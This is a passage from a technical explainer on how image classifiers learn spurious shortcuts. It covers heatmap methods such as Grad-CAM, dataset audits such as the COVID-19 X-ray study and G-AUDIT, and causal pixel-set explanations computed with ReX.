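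The two studies used different measures, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether more data helps. Wang and colleagues, who found that more data alone did not reliably reduce the drop, measured the difference in accuracy between groups. Sarridis and colleagues measured accuracy on the hardest group. If more data raised accuracy equally on every group, accuracy on the hardest group would improve but the difference between groups would not shrink.

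Results from both studies favour carefully filtered data. Sarridis and colleagues report average worst-group accuracies of 78.7% for models trained on one filtered set and 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. They attribute the 25-point difference to filtering alone, but the models also had different architectures, and another filtered set of about two billion pairs gave 62.8%, almost the same as the 62.2% for a loosely filtered one.

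CounterAnimal allows a cleaner comparison because Wang and colleagues tested the same architecture with several training sets. The drop in accuracy was 16.0 points for the model trained on two billion loosely filtered pairs and 9.4 points for the model trained on one billion carefully filtered pairs. The second model was also more accurate on the easy photographs, at 89.3% compared with 82.2%, so part of its advantage may come from recognising animals better against any background.

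## Finding cues that nobody thought to test

The tests of shape, texture and background all start with a cue that someone already suspects. A developer who has never thought of the metal token on an X-ray won't think to remove it. Searches for unsuspected cues often begin with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a picture that a formula scores as having the most influence on the output.

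### How a heatmap works

Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, uses the last convolutional layer of a CNN. In a ResNet-50, this layer has 2,048 filters, and each produces a 7 × 7 grid of responses that covers the picture. To make a heatmap for the label "cow":

1. Calculate how much the score for "cow" would change if each response rose slightly. This is the gradient.
2. Average the gradients over each filter's grid, which gives one weight per filter.
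3. Multiply each grid by its filter's weight, add up the grids and set negative totals to zero.
4. Stretch the result over the picture.

heat at position p = max(0, sum over filters k of w(k) × A(k, p))

Here A(k, p) is the response of filter k at position p, and w(k) is the filter's weight. In an invented example, two filters have weights of 0.5 and −0.5. If their responses over the cow's head are 4 and 0, the heat there is 2. If their responses over a fence are 2 and 4, the heat there is −1, so the map doesn't highlight the fence.

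A hot region in a heatmap doesn't show which of its properties mattered. If the heatmap highlights grass, the network may be responding to its colour, texture or brightness. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, gave each class of handwritten digits its own background colour and trained a CNN that reached almost 100% accuracy. They point out that a heatmap would probably highlight the background but couldn't show that its colour was the shortcut. A hot region can also cover two things at once, such as the cougar and wires in an example from Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* (2021).

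High heat in a region also doesn't prove that the region caused the output. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the network's internal responses, but removing a meadow is a large change. Each position in the last layer also takes in information from a much wider area of the image than the square it occupies in the heatmap.

### Explanations tested on planted cues

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations expose shortcuts by training networks whose shortcuts they already knew. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a cue to the training images of a single class.

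They confirmed by intervention that each network had learned its cue. They added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured the share that it then assigned to the cue's class. A network counted as relying on the cue if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every cue. They then compared the two kinds of network using four gradient-based heatmap methods, which did not include Grad-CAM.

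The table shows how closely the plain gradient, the simplest kind of heatmap, matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. All the test pictures contained the tag. The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

| Pictures | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

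The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network did not use it as when it did. On the dogs, the heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for the network that did not use it. So a highlighted tag is poor evidence of a shortcut unless it can be compared with the heatmap of a normal network.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only pictures without one. On such pictures, three of the four methods gave maps that differed considerably between the two kinds of network (similarities of 0.32 to 0.42). But a developer usually has no normal network to compare with, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't there. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

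Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew that it might rely on a spurious cue and others did not. Each saw either the classifier's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: a heatmap, a list of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, such as stripes.

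The median ratings for classifiers that relied on a planted cue, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were as follows.

| Explanation | People not told about possible cues | People told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had no warning somewhat more cautious, but only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the classifier. Most students in the husky experiment did name the snow after seeing marked regions, but that cue was easy to see.

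### Searching ImageNet class by class

A whole dataset can contain millions of pictures, too many for people to inspect, so Singla and Feizi asked people about units inside a network instead. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because the units of such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. Their procedure had four steps.

1. For each class, they multiplied the average response of each of the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer by its weight for that class. They kept the five units with the largest products.
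2. For each unit, they collected the five pictures that activated it most, with heatmaps. They also altered each picture to increase the unit's response, which exaggerates whatever the unit detects. In the cougar picture, this brought out the wires.
3. Five paid online workers judged whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious.
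4. They used the unit's heatmaps to mark the same feature in 65 pictures of the class, so that nobody had to outline it by hand. In a check of the spurious units, most workers agreed in 152 of 160 cases that the strongest and weakest of these pictures highlighted the same thing.

The workers judged 1,160 units in 232 classes and found 160 spurious ones, spread over 93 classes. The researchers chose classes on which networks were especially accurate or inaccurate, so this isn't an estimate for all of ImageNet. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five units counted as spurious. The definition treats anything outside the object as spurious, which is strict for a class like space bar, since a space bar seldom appears without a keyboard.

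Singla and Feizi then added random noise to the marked regions and tested an ordinary ResNet-50. It recognised 95.4% of the unaltered pictures of drakes, or male ducks. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any part of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region did at least 20% more damage than noise on some part of the object. This comparison is lenient because it can pair the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging part of the object. Averaged over the classes, noise did about as much damage in spurious regions as on the objects.

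Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 classes for a more serious fault, which is a spurious feature that can trigger a class's label even when no object of that class is in the picture. They call such a feature harmful. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if a network labels an empty feeder "hummingbird".

They also started from unit responses multiplied by class weights, but looked for combinations of units. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most between its training pictures. This separates subgroups, such as hummingbirds in flight and hummingbirds at feeders. The class's score is then a constant plus one contribution from each combination.

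For each of the 128 most variable combinations, the researchers started from a plain grey image and adjusted it to increase that combination's contribution. They kept the ten combinations whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. If an image made this way shows a feeder but no bird, and the network confidently labels it a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful cue.

A researcher looked at each of these images alongside five training pictures and their heatmaps. The researcher marked a combination as spurious only if the grey image mainly showed something other than the object, all five pictures contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

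By comparison, a later search of all of ImageNet with Singla and Feizi's method found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The counts differ partly because that method looks for any spurious feature, not just harmful ones. It also checks five individual units per class, which often respond to similar pictures. It missed the feeder for hummingbirds, although about 15% of the training pictures show a feeder and another 15% show part of one.

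Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained a spurious feature but not the object. They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 spurious features, mostly by ranking nine million pictures by the relevant contribution. Networks labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They also labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

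Each network's score, its AUC, is the chance that it gives the label a higher probability for a random picture of the real object than for a random picture of the spurious feature alone. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. ConvNeXt-L, a large CNN, averaged 0.80 when trained only on ImageNet and 0.91 when first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. The larger version has classes for some of the spurious features, including feeders and flags, which may be why the earlier training helped. A large CLIP model also scored 0.91.

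These scores don't estimate how often a network mislabels feeders in general, because the collection includes only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks mislabeled. They also don't identify the exact cue. Many of the photographs for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, and feeders have parts that imitate flowers, so the network may be responding to something red and petal-shaped.

### Counting which edits change the label

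Hinns and Martens look for shortcuts by editing pictures. Software divides each picture into segments and names them, for example "rock" or "tree". Their program then blurs, recolours or repaints one segment at a time, runs the classifier, and records every edit that changes the label. For each name, they count the segments whose editing changed the label and call this count the counterfactual frequency. People have to choose the list of names and the kind of edit, but they don't have to judge individual pictures.

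The method worked well on pictures of people climbing, who were all on natural rock in the training set. A CNN scored 99.4% on training pictures of the six activities but 21.4% on test pictures with different surroundings. Blurring rock accounted for 46.2% of the edits that changed "climbing" to another label, followed by blurring trees at 11.7%. The training pictures alone were therefore enough to raise the suspicion that the CNN relied on rock.

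A rare cue can seem unimportant when its effect is measured over all pictures. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras, or about 5% of all the pictures. Repainting the watermark changed the label in only 1.2% of all pictures, while blurring trees changed it in 5.3%. But trees appeared in more pictures than watermarks did. When the software found a watermark, editing it changed the label 24.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% when it found trees.

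Even by that measure, the watermark barely stood out, since banners scored 23.8%. The software could find watermarks only because the researchers had included them in the search. A search using its standard list of 133 names would have missed them.

The edits can also have side effects. When the researchers replaced the water around ImageNet's rowing boats with grass, a ResNet-50 changed its label for about 70% of the segments, but the image generator sometimes distorted the rowers' faces or added text. A control repainting the water as different water, as Mixed-Same does for backgrounds, would show how much of that 70% came from the repainting itself. Hinns and Martens demonstrate their method on only a few classes, so their results don't show how many ImageNet classes have shortcuts.

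### Searching with only the model's outputs

Many commercial classifiers run on a company's servers, and outsiders can't inspect their weights or training pictures. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for cues using only the probabilities a classifier returns.

Their system starts with a vague description, such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws it, and the classifier estimates the probability that the image belongs to the class under study. One language model is told whether the probability is rising and how far it is from the target, and suggests changes. Another rewrites the description. The loop runs for up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each, or roughly four hours per class. The system also generates images from single words in the best descriptions and keeps the five words whose images get the highest probabilities. For "dog sled",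 these words might include "husky" and "snow".

Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on 30 ImageNet classes by measuring how similar UNBOX's words were in meaning to each class's real name. For a ResNet-50, UNBOX scored 0.64, while the best method with access to the network's weights and to pictures scored 0.77. For a vision transformer, UNBOX scored 0.49 and the best of the other methods scored 0.40. These scores show that UNBOX can identify a class, but they don't measure whether it finds shortcuts, because a list that matched the class name perfectly might contain none.

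In a test on Waterbirds, the search started from "a picture of a bird", and a vision-language model described every drawing that the classifier confidently assigned to the target class. The most common descriptions included "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers used the descriptions to sort the training pictures into groups and retrained the classifier, which then reached 88.6% accuracy on its worst group. Unlike the search, retraining required the original pictures.

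However, the image generator has its own associations. If it tends to generate ducks on ponds, "water" will be common in the descriptions even when the classifier uses only the duck. Generating the same duck with and without the pond would test whether the pond affects the classifier's output.

### An audit of chest X-rays

A cue found by any of these methods is a hypothesis until an intervention shows that editing the cue changes the output more than a comparable edit elsewhere does. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) started with a suspicion and then tested it with an intervention.

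Several research groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different places, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this situation with 408 positive X-rays from scientific articles and websites, and negative ones from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. They assembled a second dataset from one region of Spain, where the positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one.

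A CNN trained on the first dataset did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. A CNN trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset. Simpler networks did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them, so differences in labelling didn't explain it.

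**Heatmaps.** The researchers used a method called Expected Gradients. It blends the picture gradually with other pictures, here X-rays without COVID-19, and averages the gradients along the way:

importance of pixel i = average of (x(i) − x′(i)) × gradient at x′ + a(x − x′)

where x is the picture, x′ is a randomly chosen comparison picture and a is a random number between 0 and 1. Averaging helps when an output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the pixel is 2 in the picture and 0 in the comparison, the gradient at the picture itself is zero. Along the way, it averages 0.5, so the pixel's importance is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly how much the output differs between the two pictures.

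The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

**Generated images.** The researchers next trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. An X-ray converted by one generator and then converted back by the other had to roughly match the original, which discouraged needless changes. The generators altered the lungs in ways that fit the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

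The generators learned what distinguishes the two sets of pictures, which is not necessarily what the classifier uses. When DeGrave and colleagues gave the classifier the converted pictures, its label reliably changed. They conclude that the generators had altered most of the features the classifier relied on, but the result shows only that the generators had altered enough of those features to change the label.

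**Interventions.** To test the side markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers raised the negative X-ray's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of the random swaps raised them more. The positive X-ray's log odds fell by 5.63, more than after any random swap. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive X-rays, raised the log odds by 6.57. These results confirm that the markers and the patient's position can affect the output, but they come from individual X-rays and so don't measure the average effect.

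Testing a classifier at another hospital can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, almost as well at new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a classifier can use it and still be accurate at the new ones. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their classifier's performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the performance came from shortcuts that also worked at new hospitals.

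### Checking the data before training

The X-ray shortcuts came from how people assembled the pictures, so it makes sense to check a dataset before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut in COVID-19 X-ray collections. In these tests, sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, each network can only look for a shortcut that someone has already identified.

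*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, by Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), presents a broader tool, G-AUDIT, developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. ICT&health reported on it in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026). The tool goes through everything recorded about each picture, such as the patient's age or the year, and calculates two quantities.

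- *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label, in bits: uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Say that half of a set of skin lesions are malignant, and that rulers appear next to 80% of the malignant ones and 20% of the others (invented figures). Uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the utility is 0.28 before a correction for chance.
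- *Detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the picture.

If the disease produces the picture's appearance, a network could predict that a ruler is present by recognising a malignant lesion rather than by detecting the ruler. To prevent this, the tool trains separate networks on malignant and benign pictures. If the label instead depends on the picture, splitting the data by label could create a false link between picture and attribute, so the tool trains on all the pictures together.

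Drenkow and colleagues applied this to a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion pictures.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. Networks could still infer the original size after the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions.

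To estimate the damage, the researchers added an artificial mark with similar utility to the training pictures, then reversed its link to the label in the test pictures. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect than the mark and their links to the label may not reverse. A high score doesn't show that a classifier uses an attribute or that it would be wrong to use it, so the researchers treat high scores as hypotheses for experts to assess.

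The tool can only test attributes that somebody has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a dataset in which a cancer clinic often photographed lesions next to a ruler, while a general clinic used a different camera. The records that Drenkow and colleagues audited have no entry for rulers, so the tool could at best point to them indirectly, through the image sizes or years associated with the clinics that used them.

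## Finding the pixels that are enough for a prediction

A heatmap highlights pixels but doesn't show whether they are enough to produce the label. Hiding the rest of the picture and running the classifier again tests this directly. If the classifier still outputs "bus" when only a wheel is visible, the wheel is enough to produce that label. The search for such sets of pixels draws on a theory of what caused one particular event, so it explains single predictions and not a classifier's average behaviour.

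### Treating a classifier as a causal model

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) represents a classifier and one picture as a small causal model. Each pixel has a variable that equals 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a mask replaces that value with a fixed baseline. Masking a pixel is an intervention in this model. The output O equals 1 if the classifier gives the masked picture the same label as the original, and 0 otherwise.

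This model assumes that no pixel affects another, although a cat's eye usually appears near a cat's ear. Chockler and Halpern, in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), concede that the assumption is false in general and adopt it because it simplifies the search. Chockler and colleagues defend it by pointing out that covering the ear in an image file doesn't change the eye's pixels. That defence works for the classifier's output, which depends only on the file, but it wouldn't work for the true label, because the cat is a common cause of the ear and the eye.

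Suppose that a picture of a bus consists of four tiles, and that the classifier answers "bus" whenever tile A is visible together with B or C:

O = A and (B or C)

Masking A changes the answer, but masking B alone does not, because C is still there. B is therefore not a cause of the answer under the simplest test of causation, which is whether the outcome would have changed without the supposed cause.

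Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* handles such cases. Let M be the model, u the actual situation, X a group of variables whose actual values are x, and φ the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually occurred, or (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- AC2: Giving X some other values x′ would have prevented φ, possibly while holding some other variables W at their actual values w, or (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
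- AC3: No smaller part of X satisfies AC2.

A standard example shows why AC2 allows some variables to be held fixed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But his rock never actually hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle doesn't break without her throw. Her throw is therefore an actual cause. When pixels don't affect each other, holding some fixed makes no difference, so W can be empty.

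With all four tiles visible, {A} is an actual cause of the label "bus". {B, C} is also an actual cause, because masking both tiles changes the label but masking only one does not. D is not part of any actual cause.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines three kinds of pixel set, where u₀ is the fully masked image and u₁ is the original.

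| Set S | Test | In the four-tile picture |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Showing only S restores the label: (M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1](O = 1) | {A, B} and {A, C} |
| Necessary | Masking only S removes the label: (M, u₁) ⊨ [S ← 0](O = 0) | {A} and {B, C} |
| Complete | S passes both tests | {A, B} and {A, C} |

Each set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be sufficient. Two minimal sets can still differ in size, so one may be a wheel and another a larger piece of windscreen.

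Sufficient and complete sets coincide here only because every sufficient set includes A. If B and C were each enough for "bus" on their own, {B} would be sufficient, but masking it would leave C, and the label would still be "bus". The complete set would then be {B, C}.

A sufficient set of pixels only has to make the original label the most likely one, even if its probability is low. A ResNet-50 gave "washbasin" a probability of 0.60 for one whole photograph but 0.04 for its sufficient set. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require a minimum share of the original confidence. A larger, complete set raised the probability to 0.757, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". Matching the original 0.60 took 82% of the picture, including pixels that lowered the classifier's confidence. In their tests on three networks, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the picture, while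 complete sets with the original confidence averaged about 53%.

### How ReX searches for a sufficient set

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and so 2^50,176 possible sets of pixels. Even deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete, so a fast exact method is unlikely. ReX, a program by Chockler and colleagues, searches for an approximate answer.

1. Split the picture into four rectangles at random.
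2. Mask every combination of rectangles and run the classifier on each result.
3. Score each rectangle's responsibility for the label.
4. Take the smallest combination that kept the label and split its rectangles again. If the label needs two rectangles, keep one visible while splitting the other, then swap.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same score.
6. Repeat from 20 random starting splits. Divide each rectangle's score evenly among its pixels, and average the results into a map.
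7. Start from a fully masked picture and reveal pixels from the highest score down until the original label returns.

For the four-tile picture, step 2 gives 14 partly masked versions, of which five keep the label "bus". The score in step 3 is

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other tiles that must already be masked, with the label still intact, before masking this tile changes the label.

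| Tile | Tiles to mask first | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 |
| B | C | 1/2 |
| C | B | 1/2 |
| D | No choice works | 0 |

ReX would reveal tiles in this order, testing A alone, which fails, and then A with B, which succeeds. It would return {A, B}, or {A, C} if it ranked C above B.

Not all published definitions give these scores. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) defines responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that includes the variable. Under this definition, the causes {A} and {B, C} give the same scores as the table. But the formal definition in the 2026 paper uses the smallest *sufficient* set that includes the variable, which gives A, B and C 1/2 each and so doesn't show that the label requires A.

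The result may contain unnecessary pixels, because step 7 adds pixels but never removes them. If two separate spots would each be enough, the program may reveal parts of both before either is complete. The search also relies on important pixels lying in important rectangles, so it could miss an important pixel surrounded by irrelevant ones, although the researchers say they haven't seen this in practice.

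### Comparison with other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other tools on two CNNs (a ResNet-50 and a large ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer. They used ImageNet photographs, two collections in which people had outlined the objects (VOC2012 and ECSSD), and ImageNet photographs with added black patches that did not change the label. Each tool ranked the pixels, and the researchers revealed them in that order until the model gave its original label again.

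They also measured insertion curves, which track the classifier's confidence as pixels are added in rank order. The score is the area under the curve divided by the confidence for the whole picture. It can exceed 1 because some pixels lower the confidence.

The table shows some ImageNet results. LIME hides different segments of a picture and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs, while RISE averages over many random masks.

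| Tool | Set size, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Set size, transformer | Insertion, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 16.9% | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 62.8% | 0.29 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 22.5% | 0.73 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 33.6% | 0.60 |

ReX found the smallest sets on average in all 12 combinations of network and collection. This is expected, because it was designed to find small sets under exactly this kind of masking. ReX had the best insertion score in seven combinations, and LIME had the best in the other five, including all four that used the transformer. The paper's summary gives the average size of ReX's sets as 3% to 5% of the picture, but that holds only for the two CNNs. For the transformer, they averaged 14% to 22%.

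The results for overlap with the object were mixed too. For the ResNet-50 on VOC2012, 64% of ReX's set lay inside the outlined object, compared with 32% for the next best tool. On ECSSD, the shares were 67% for Grad-CAM, 65% for LIME and 62% for ReX. In the photographs with black patches, 97% of ReX's set lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools.

However, overlap with the object is a questionable measure of an explanation. If a network labels cows by the grass, a correct explanation would highlight the grass and score badly. The black patches are a fairer test, because the researchers knew that adding them had not changed the label.

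### Pixel sets in fifteen networks

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) uses ReX to compare 15 networks from five families on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Family | Average set size, range across three networks |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA (large vision transformers) | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| Other vision transformers | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet | 13.4% to 14.4% |
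| Inception (older CNNs) | 23.0% to 25.0% |

The family alone doesn't determine these sizes. The three ResNets here needed about 14% of the picture, while the ResNet-50 in the comparison of tools needed about 3%. Those networks differ in depth and training, and the families in the table also differ in size and training data.

To compare where the sets lay, the researchers took the most accurate network from each family and calculated

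overlap = 2 × shared pixels / (pixels in set 1 + pixels in set 2)

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for separate ones. The averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Part of this disagreement follows from the sizes. A set covering 5.4% of the picture and one covering 23% can't score above about 0.38, even if the first lies entirely inside the second.

Sets were also larger when the network was wrong, by an average of 2.6 percentage points after adjusting for differences between networks. Kelly and colleagues suggest that set size could help flag doubtful predictions, but an effect this small wouldn't reliably separate right from wrong answers on its own.

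### Several sets in the same picture

Networks may also seem to rely on different parts of a picture because it can contain several sufficient sets of pixels, and these comparisons use only one for each network. In their 2023 paper, Chockler and colleagues searched for others by moving a circular window over the responsibility map. The program masks everything outside the window. If the network doesn't give the original label, the program enlarges the window or moves it towards higher responsibility. Once the network gives that label, the program removes the pixels that aren't needed for it.

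In 3,590 of 3,923 ImageNet pictures (92%), at least two sets of pixels with none in common were each enough for a ResNet-50's prediction. The share was 48% when each set had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence.

In a photograph of a tennis player that the network labelled "racket", two of the sets included part of the racket. A third contained part of the player's shorts and no racket, yet the network was slightly more confident in the label with this set than with the others (0.25 compared with about 0.23). A tool that stopped at the first set could have missed this. The shorts are sufficient in this picture but probably not necessary, since masking them would leave the racket visible. Testing the network on photographs of players without rackets would show whether the shorts cause it to make mistakes.

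### What masking does to the answer

A set of pixels that is sufficient for a label when all other pixels are set to the baseline value may not be sufficient when more of the image is visible. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a ResNet-50 that labelled both a photograph and a small patch of it "ladybug". Revealing at most 20 more pixels of the photograph alongside the patch changed the label to a young newt.

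The baseline also limits which pixels a set can contain. If the baseline is black, revealing a black cat's black pixels changes nothing, so a minimal set will never include them. ReX sets masked pixels to 0 after the network's usual preprocessing. This value isn't necessarily black, but the same problem arises for whatever colour it represents. Kelly and Chockler also define sets that must remain sufficient under several kinds of mask, which is a stricter and more useful test.

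The mask itself can even cause a new label. The 2023 text *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reproduces an example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) in which researchers masked parts of a photograph of a flatworm. Whichever parts they masked, a ResNet-50 labelled the result "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that "crossword" is not unreasonable given the pattern of squares. A small vision transformer kept the original label or gave a reasonable one.

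This makes set sizes harder to compare. Kelly and colleagues point out that a network can have small sets only if it handles pictures unlike those it trained on, so size partly measures tolerance of masks. By that reasoning, transformers should have small sets if they generally handle such pictures as well as the one in the flatworm example. In the comparison of tools, though, the transformer's sets were about five times as large as the ResNet-50's. The networks and masks differed, so the two results don't conflict, but they show that set size has no simple interpretation.

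### Filling the hidden region with something plausible

Another option is to replace the hidden pixels with a likely continuation of the picture. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the classifier's answer without a region as an average:

P(label | visible pixels) = average of P(label | visible pixels, infill)

where an image generator draws each infill to suit the visible pixels. If three infills for a goose's hidden head give "goose" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 (invented figures), the answer without the head is 0.7.

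Their program gives each pixel a probability of staying visible. It repeatedly samples masks, fills in the hidden pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities to keep the label's score high with as few original pixels as possible. This took about a minute per picture. They also tried the opposite task, finding the smallest region whose removal lowers the score, but the resulting maps contained more artefacts. They suspect that this task is too easy, because a change can lower the score by favouring any of the 999 other labels.

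They compared the generator with a constant average colour, blur and random noise on 1,971 ImageNet pictures. They measured artefacts by the share of marked pixels that lay outside a box around the object, and the generator had the lowest share. But this measure also counts any real use of the background as an artefact.

Infilling can also hide a background shortcut. If someone removes part of a meadow, the generator will probably fill the gap with more meadow, so the classifier can still use the grass. Filling the gap with a constant colour removes the grass but produces a strange picture. It is safer to run both tests and examine further any region that matters under only one of them.

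### Counterfactual scans without an image generator

Masking works especially badly for the label "no tumour". A fully masked scan may already get that label, in which case the sufficient set is empty. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that masking unimportant regions pushed a tumour classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour stayed visible. For "no tumour" predictions, asking what change would have produced the label "tumour" is more informative.

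Medical researchers usually make counterfactual images with an image generator, which can add associations of its own. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, instead reuse pixel values from scans that the classifier has already labelled positive.

1. Use ReX to find a sufficient or complete set for every positive scan in a reference collection.
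2. For a scan labelled healthy, find the positive scan with the most similar pixel values, and list the values in its set.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the centre of the other scan's set.
4. Move each pixel inside the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the label stays the same, take a larger step. If no step within a distance limit works, enlarge the rectangle.
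6. Once the label changes, smooth the rectangle's edges.

The researchers tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative. Using complete sets, they changed the label of 85% of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. They changed the label of 67% of the skin lesion pictures within a distance of 0.48.

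The researchers compared these results with those of two image generators, a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a second network. The GAN changed the label of most brain scans, but the pixel-by-pixel difference between each result and its original was larger than the difference between the two scans in 99% of pairs in the collection. Its outputs were also unusually similar to one another, as if it had learned one standard alteration. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the skin pictures, both generators changed more labels than the new method did.

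Measuring success within a distance limit favours a method that looks for small edits, and both generators used default training settings. The new method also needs varied positive scans to borrow from, and clinicians have not yet tested whether its pictures help them.

The edited scans aren't meant to look like real disease. The method copies pixel values without their arrangement, so it can't reproduce a tumour's shape. If a slightly brighter rectangle is enough for the label "tumour", a developer learns that the classifier can give that label without a tumour's characteristic outline.

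Like a heatmap, a pixel set from ReX doesn't show which property of its pixels mattered. The ladybug patch contains red colour, black spots and part of a curved edge, and the mask adds a new outline where the visible pixels meet the baseline. To find out which of these produced the label, someone has to edit them separately, for example by turning the patch grey but keeping its spots and edges.

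## Measuring the effect of one named cue

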